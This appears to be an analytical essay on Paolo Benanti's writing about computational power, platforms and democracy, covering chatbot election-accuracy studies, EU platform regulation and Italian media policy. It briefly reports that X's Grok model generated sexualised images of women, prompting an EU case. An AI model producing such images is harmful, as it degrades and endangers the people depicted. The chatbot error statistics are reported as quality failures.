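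AI services often give unreliable answers about elections. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI services on 63 close races, using questions that people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the interim results. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. The error rate on these questions was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

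Other tests counted different things and produced higher rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported a test of four chatbots by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

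If 12% of adults each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, then roughly 0.7% of adults would have received a misleading answer. That could matter in a close race, but only if the errors hurt one side more than the other. Answer quality also seems to vary by language. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

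These are failures of quality, and they don't show that any company is steering voters. The large differences between services also suggest that voters are better off with several competing chatbots than with one, since a single dominant service would repeat its mistakes to everyone. Journalists still gather much of the information the chatbots use, though the AI companies' software now selects and summarises it. Gardner reports that local and regional news outlets made up 17% of the sources the chatbots cited, national outlets 10.8% and campaign websites 4.6%.

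Benanti foresaw little of this detail in the book's conclusions. In the extract, he predicts a general dependence on AI services whose workings users can't see, and that prediction has held up well. He mentions neither chatbots as a source of news nor open-weight models, although ChatGPT had been public for two years and Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. By Raschka's measure, that model was 71 days behind the best closed one.

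### Benanti's argument in 2026

*La nuova logica del dominio* fills part of this gap. In Maffettone's summary of the argument, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, shift the source of power from a hierarchy that controls information to control of the processes that generate it. This describes the phone assistant better than anything in the extract does, because the assistant generates a new text in response to the voter's question.

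The 2026 book also has a more developed theory of power. Michel Foucault studied discipline in particular places, such as factories, prisons and psychiatric hospitals. Gilles Deleuze later argued that control had spread everywhere. Benanti follows Deleuze in his account of computational power. One of his examples is that car buyers increasingly acquire a licence to use a product that runs on the maker's software. People can leave a factory at the end of a shift more easily than they can leave a network that payments, travel and conversation depend on.

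In the extract, Benanti sees the danger mainly in where the computers are. By 2026 he also accuses the computers' owners of having a political programme. According to Maffettone, Benanti sees large corporations adopting a technocratic ideology that moves between free-market libertarianism and the authoritarian right, with the investor Peter Thiel among its "priests".

The reviews Laterza has collected are favourable. *Perché leggere il libro di padre Benanti* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, who calls the book a deep and cautionary meditation. Gaggi praises Benanti's technical competence, though he finds the chapters on the history of technology much more straightforward than the philosophical ones. Scaringella, in *Inchiostri*, values the book for its questions about who will control digital infrastructure and set ethical standards. Maffettone's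 review is the most detailed, but he is hardly detached, since he wrote *Noi e la macchina* (2024) with Benanti, as well as an essay, *The Colonization of Judgment*, on the power to govern what people think.

None of these reviewers challenges Benanti's largest claim, which in Maffettone's summary is that digital technology has produced the greatest concentration of power in human history. This is hard to accept without a way to measure power. Totalitarian states controlled their subjects' food, work and freedom to travel, and could kill them. Benanti would reply that computational power shapes the opinions and habits of billions of people at once, without force. But in the experiments on social media feeds, changing the algorithm moved opinions slightly or not at all, which is weak support for such a large claim.

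Benanti turned to the industry's vocabulary in an article for the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* on 6 May 2026. Benanti (2026), in *Tre nodi da considerare tra emancipazione digitale e difesa dei diritti*, argues that part of the technology industry uses the language of democracy to escape democratic control. He examines three terms:

- "Democratisation" once meant progress towards more representative government. Now it means making something widely available, such as journalism or finance, without asking what makes it reliable.
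- "Decentralisation" sounds like the opposite of authoritarian rule, but those who promote it seldom say which power they would distribute, to whom, or who would hold the recipients to account. In practice, power often passes to companies and software developers whom nobody elected.
- Freedom of speech protects citizens from censorship by the state. Technology companies have turned it into an argument against any regulation, even by elected parliaments, while excusing themselves from moderating what users post.

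His main example is Bitcoin, whose supporters promised to free finance from elites, although a thousand addresses now hold 40% of it. The figure is an imperfect measure of how concentrated ownership is, because an address is not a person, and exchanges keep many customers' coins at a single address. The objection to the rhetoric still holds, since a currency can run on thousands of computers and have very few large owners.

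The article also undermines Benanti's own history of computing. In the extract, he says the microprocessor "democratised" computing power simply by putting it in more hands, a use of the word he now condemns. If wide availability isn't democracy, the personal computer did not make anyone's government more accountable, and the cloud can't have taken away democratic control that people never had. They have lost some independence, though, because a personal computer kept working even if its maker disapproved of its owner.

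Although Benanti does not discuss AI models in the article, his questions about decentralisation apply well to open weights. Publishing a model's weights gives anyone with enough hardware the power to run and alter it. Accountability is the weak point, because no public body can recall the weights or check how each user has changed them. Public ownership offers one partial answer. In Switzerland, as Mozilla describes, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Citizens still can't control what others do with that model, but they can hold a public institution responsible for how it was made.

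## What Benanti proposes

In the extract, Benanti responds to the attack on the Capitol by calling for stricter rules for digital platforms and for the platforms to bear more responsibility for what they do. He adds that no attempt at this has yet succeeded. He also asks how to make computational power compatible with democratic institutions and "domesticated" to them, as the Portuguese translation puts it.

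Benanti names no law, regulator or technical design that would achieve this. In the extract, he largely leaves the question in the book's subtitle to his readers. He writes that the future depends on how people think about these events and how they decide to defend computational democracy against the platforms. His Spanish publisher, Encuentro, presents the book as an invitation to reflect on a more ethical and human future and mentions no measures either.

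His idea of what a theologian can contribute may explain some of this. In his January 2026 interview with Omnes, he said that Catholic social teaching offers questions, not answers, and that these questions protect human dignity and work. He has been more concrete as an adviser to governments. The proposals below come from his talks and interviews and from an official report, so they reflect his views but not necessarily what he wrote in the book.

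### Monopoly and chips

Benanti tells the same story of Tahrir Square and the Capitol in *Il giornalismo di fronte alle sfide dell'AI*, a talk from shortly before the European elections of June 2024. There he gives a clearer cause for the decline. People came to regard the Internet as a collective good, but no global rules protected it, and a few large companies took it over. He concludes that calling something a collective good achieves little unless access to it is free of monopoly. He expects the same outcome for AI if a few companies control it.

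In the same talk, he calls computing capacity the main bottleneck, ahead of data. The advanced chips that AI needs come from Taiwan but depend on the patents of Nvidia, an American company. Europe would have to invest in chips or find an alternative, and he admits it lacks the industry to do so quickly.

This is the nearest he comes to a remedy for the "oligarchy of the cloud", but it is only partial. European chips and data centres would make it harder for Washington to cut off a European judge's online services. They would not spread power among citizens, because users may have no more control over a data centre in Milan than over one in Virginia. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which Benanti doesn't mention in the talk, deals more directly with monopoly. It obliges the largest technology companies to open parts of their services to competitors, and in April 2025 the European Commission used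 it to fine Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

### Editors, algorithms and a moratorium

Speaking to Omnes, Benanti asked why a newspaper editor can end up in court over an article while the algorithm that chooses what he reads on a social network "is free of everything". The contrast is especially sharp in Italy, where the penal code holds an editor-in-chief responsible for failing to prevent offences in the paper. European law treats a platform as a host, which is not liable for a user's illegal post as long as it doesn't know about the post, but must act promptly once it does.

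Benanti has a point, because a recommender algorithm does some of an editor's work. But no company can read everything its users post the way an editor can read a whole newspaper before it goes to press. A platform with an editor's liability would have to screen every post in advance, and it would probably delete anything that looked risky, including much that was lawful.

A narrower rule would make companies liable only for what their software promotes. Courts disagree about this. In a 2021 case involving YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that automatic recommendations do not by themselves remove a platform's protection. In August 2024, an American appeals court allowed a mother to sue TikTok over her ten-year-old daughter's death because it considered TikTok's recommendations to be the company's own speech.

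Benanti also told Omnes that journalists have a fundamental role in democracy and that they can exist only if publishers can pay them. He sees the threat less in the machine's ability to write than in how cheaply it does it. He had already warned an Italian parliamentary committee in January 2024 that newsrooms without journalists were possible, as Agenzia Vista reported.

When Omnes asked about a moratorium on AI, Benanti called it unrealistic because too much money is at stake and the United States and China compete too fiercely to trust each other to stop. He said scientists used to treat a discovery as a gain for everyone, but now if one side wins, the other loses. This is a strong argument against a voluntary worldwide pause. The same money and rivalry also make governments reluctant to pass the strict rules he wants, although a rule for services sold in Europe doesn't require the two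 countries to trust each other.

### The Italian commission

On 25 March 2024 Benanti signed the Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione's *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, a report by the government commission he chairs. The commission had heard publishers, journalists' organisations, Google, Meta and Microsoft, in hearings that began before he took over. It made four main recommendations:

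- **A register of training material.** Italian law should oblige AI developers to keep an up-to-date list of the copyrighted news content they train on. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, required only a summary.
- **Signed and time-stamped journalism.** Journalists would sign their work digitally, so that anyone could check where it came from, much as people check a banknote.
- **Fair payment.** The government should follow how publishers earn money from their content, and might extend to AI the payment that Italian law already grants them for online use of their articles.
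- **A national AI authority.** Italy should create or designate one at once, without waiting for the AI Act.

The register would let a publisher find out whether a developer had used its articles and then ask for a licence. The commission did not want publishers to withdraw their archives in large numbers, because that would make the models worse. It hoped for a market in licences, with standard contracts and a standard notice for publishers who refuse. Payment for individual answers would be harder to arrange, because nobody can reliably trace a chatbot's answer to particular articles.

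Signatures prove who published something and when, but not that it is true. They help readers who already trust the publisher. In a January 2024 survey that the commission cites, 55% of Italians trusted the press and 23% trusted social networks.

Italy has adopted only part of this programme. When the Senate passed the country's AI law in September 2025, Alberto Barachini, the government undersecretary for publishing, thanked Benanti and the commission for contributing to the text, according to the news agency AGI (2025). He emphasised the law's stronger copyright protection and its new criminal offence covering deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. But the law has no register of training material, and it gives supervision to two existing government agencies. In October 2026, Barachini was still demanding payment for content used by AI, as Italpress reported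 in *Editoria, stop allo strapotere dei colossi tecnologici* (2026).

These measures would protect the supply of reliable news but barely affect the feeds that Benanti blames for dividing the public. The commission points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which fully harmonises the rules for platforms, so member states should not add their own in the same field. Italy can therefore do little by itself about how Facebook ranks posts.

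### Algor-ethics

Benanti uses the term "algor-ethics" for building ethical limits into the design and use of algorithms. In *Hay una parte del ser humano que se transfiere a la tecnología*, a 2025 conversation with Luis Prendes of the Fundación Telefónica, he imagines telling a self-driving car to reach Madrid's airport as fast as possible. If the car took the order literally, it could ignore pedestrian crossings. The passenger wants speed only within the limits that let people live together in a city, and somebody has to give the car those limits.

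A recommender algorithm that maximises attention resembles the car without crossings. Designers applying algor-ethics would still let it predict what each user wants to see, but they would forbid some ways of holding attention. For example, they could cap the number of hostile posts in a feed or stop the algorithm from using signs of a gambling addiction to choose what to show. The experiments that demoted hostile posts suggest that such limits are technically possible and only slightly reduce the time users spend on a platform.

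The use of an algorithm matters as much as its design. Benanti told Omnes that a coffee factory can safely let an unexplainable algorithm throw out mouldy beans, because the worst mistake would only waste good coffee. A hospital that used the same algorithm to decide which emergency patient to treat first would take a very different risk. By this test, an unexplainable algorithm that suggests films needs less supervision than one that selects political news during an election.

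The car example makes the problem look easier than it is. Everybody knows what a pedestrian crossing is, a public authority painted it, and any witness can tell whether the car stopped. But people disagree about which posts are hostile, and outsiders can't see how a platform ranks them. If the company sets the limits itself, it gains more power over public debate. In Gaggi's account of the 2026 book, Benanti's answer is that politics must put ethics "at the heart of every algorithm", which turns algor-ethics into a question of law.

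### The Digital Services Act

The EU already had such a law when *Il crollo di Babele* appeared. The Digital Services Act dates from October 2022 and has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It regulates how platforms work, requiring them to accept reports of illegal content, decide on them promptly and explain their moderation rules. It keeps the conditional protection for hosts and does not make platforms monitor everything their users post.

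Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to elections, civic debate and freedom of expression. The assessment has to cover their algorithms. They must offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be nearly $10 billion, based on its 2024 revenue.

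Benanti's claim that no regulation had succeeded was slightly too sweeping even in November 2024. That April the European Commission had opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised to withdraw them from the EU for good. TikTok Lite was a small product in a few countries, but the case concerned the pursuit of attention that worries Benanti.

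Larger cases have moved slowly. The European Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for a misleading blue checkmark, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted its public data. The fine did not concern how X ranked posts. In January 2026 the Commission extended its inquiries to X's recommender algorithm and opened a case on Grok, X's AI model, which had made sexualised images of women. In February it provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations were addictive and broke the law.

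A court has already had to enforce the right to a feed without profiling. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep that choice on Facebook and Instagram, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps kept returning people to the personalised feed. The right helps only those who know about it, and the Italian communications regulator, AGCOM, notes in its *Delibera 127/26/CONS* (2026) that users know little about recommender algorithms. Switching may not make users less hostile to the other side either, since a chronological feed had no detectable effect on such hostility in the American experiments.

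The law has changed some products and given outsiders a legal route to challenge others, which is more than Benanti conceded. No one has yet shown that it can reduce polarisation or the power of the platforms. In his 2024 talk, Benanti doubted how far Europe could enforce its laws on companies based elsewhere. Europe has fined X, so it can reach a decision against such a company, but the decision took two years, which is slow when a platform can change its algorithm overnight.

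### The free-speech objection

Critics of the Digital Services Act, many of them American Republicans, call it censorship. The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued in July 2025 that the law forces companies to suppress lawful speech, even outside Europe, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed it, from entering the country.

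Their best argument concerns the systemic risks. "Civic debate" is a vague term that covers lawful opinions as well as illegal ones. A company has a reason to delete when it faces an enormous fine for doing too little and rarely any penalty for deleting too much.

The European Commission replies that the law has nothing to do with censorship. The law leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws, and it requires platforms to give reasons for removals and let users appeal. X could also have avoided its fine without deleting any posts.

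Benanti bases his reply on his May 2026 article, where he argues that free speech is a protection against the state and urges lawyers to resist extending the language of rights to companies. This answers a platform that claims a right to rank posts however it likes, but not a user who fears official pressure on the platform. If the European Commission, a public authority, pushed X to remove lawful opinions, that would be censorship by Benanti's own definition. Rules on transparency, addictive design and the choice of feed carry less of this danger, because a regulator can enforce them without judging what anyone said.

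### Babel and Jerusalem

Like *Il crollo di Babele*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about AI and begins with Babel. Leo contrasts the tower with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls in the Book of Nehemiah and asks which of the two people want to help build. Benanti advises Leo, but neither this nor their shared use of Babel shows that the book influenced the encyclical. Babel is one of the best-known stories in the Bible, and Leo could have chosen it independently.

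The second image shows what to do after the fall, which the extract does not. Nehemiah finds the city in ruins, gathers a discouraged people and starts again. In a message reported by the Order of the Holy Sepulchre, Leo says that disarming is not enough because "we must also build." In the biblical account, many families each repair the stretch of wall in front of their own house. That fits subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that smaller communities should do whatever they can for themselves, and Benanti's dislike of concentrated power. But Nehemiah also needed a permit and timber from the king of Persia, much as a small company with its own AI model may still need to rent an American data centre.

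Benanti and Leo agree on many remedies. According to the summary by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions, Leo calls for critical education to help people tell truth from falsehood, and for just rules and shared responsibility to protect freedom from digital dependence. Benanti also wants rules and responsibility, and he gives education a role. But he told Prendes that in digital matters the young now teach the old, and he proposed a pact between generations to pass on values.

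Leo's subject is wider than Benanti's. He gives a chapter to war and the automation of decisions about life and death, and he worries that the pursuit of efficiency will strip work of its human value. Benanti's concern about work is more political. He says in the interview with Omnes that he expects well-paid office jobs to disappear first, because calculation is much easier to automate than handling a teaspoon, and he fears that the resulting social tension could damage democracy.

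Benanti is more specific about institutions than Leo. He discusses courts, publishers, chip factories and a national regulator, while Leo, according to the dicastery's summary, addresses the conscience of everyone who builds or uses the technology. An appeal to conscience can influence engineers whom no regulator will visit, but it gives users no way to challenge a platform that ignores it.
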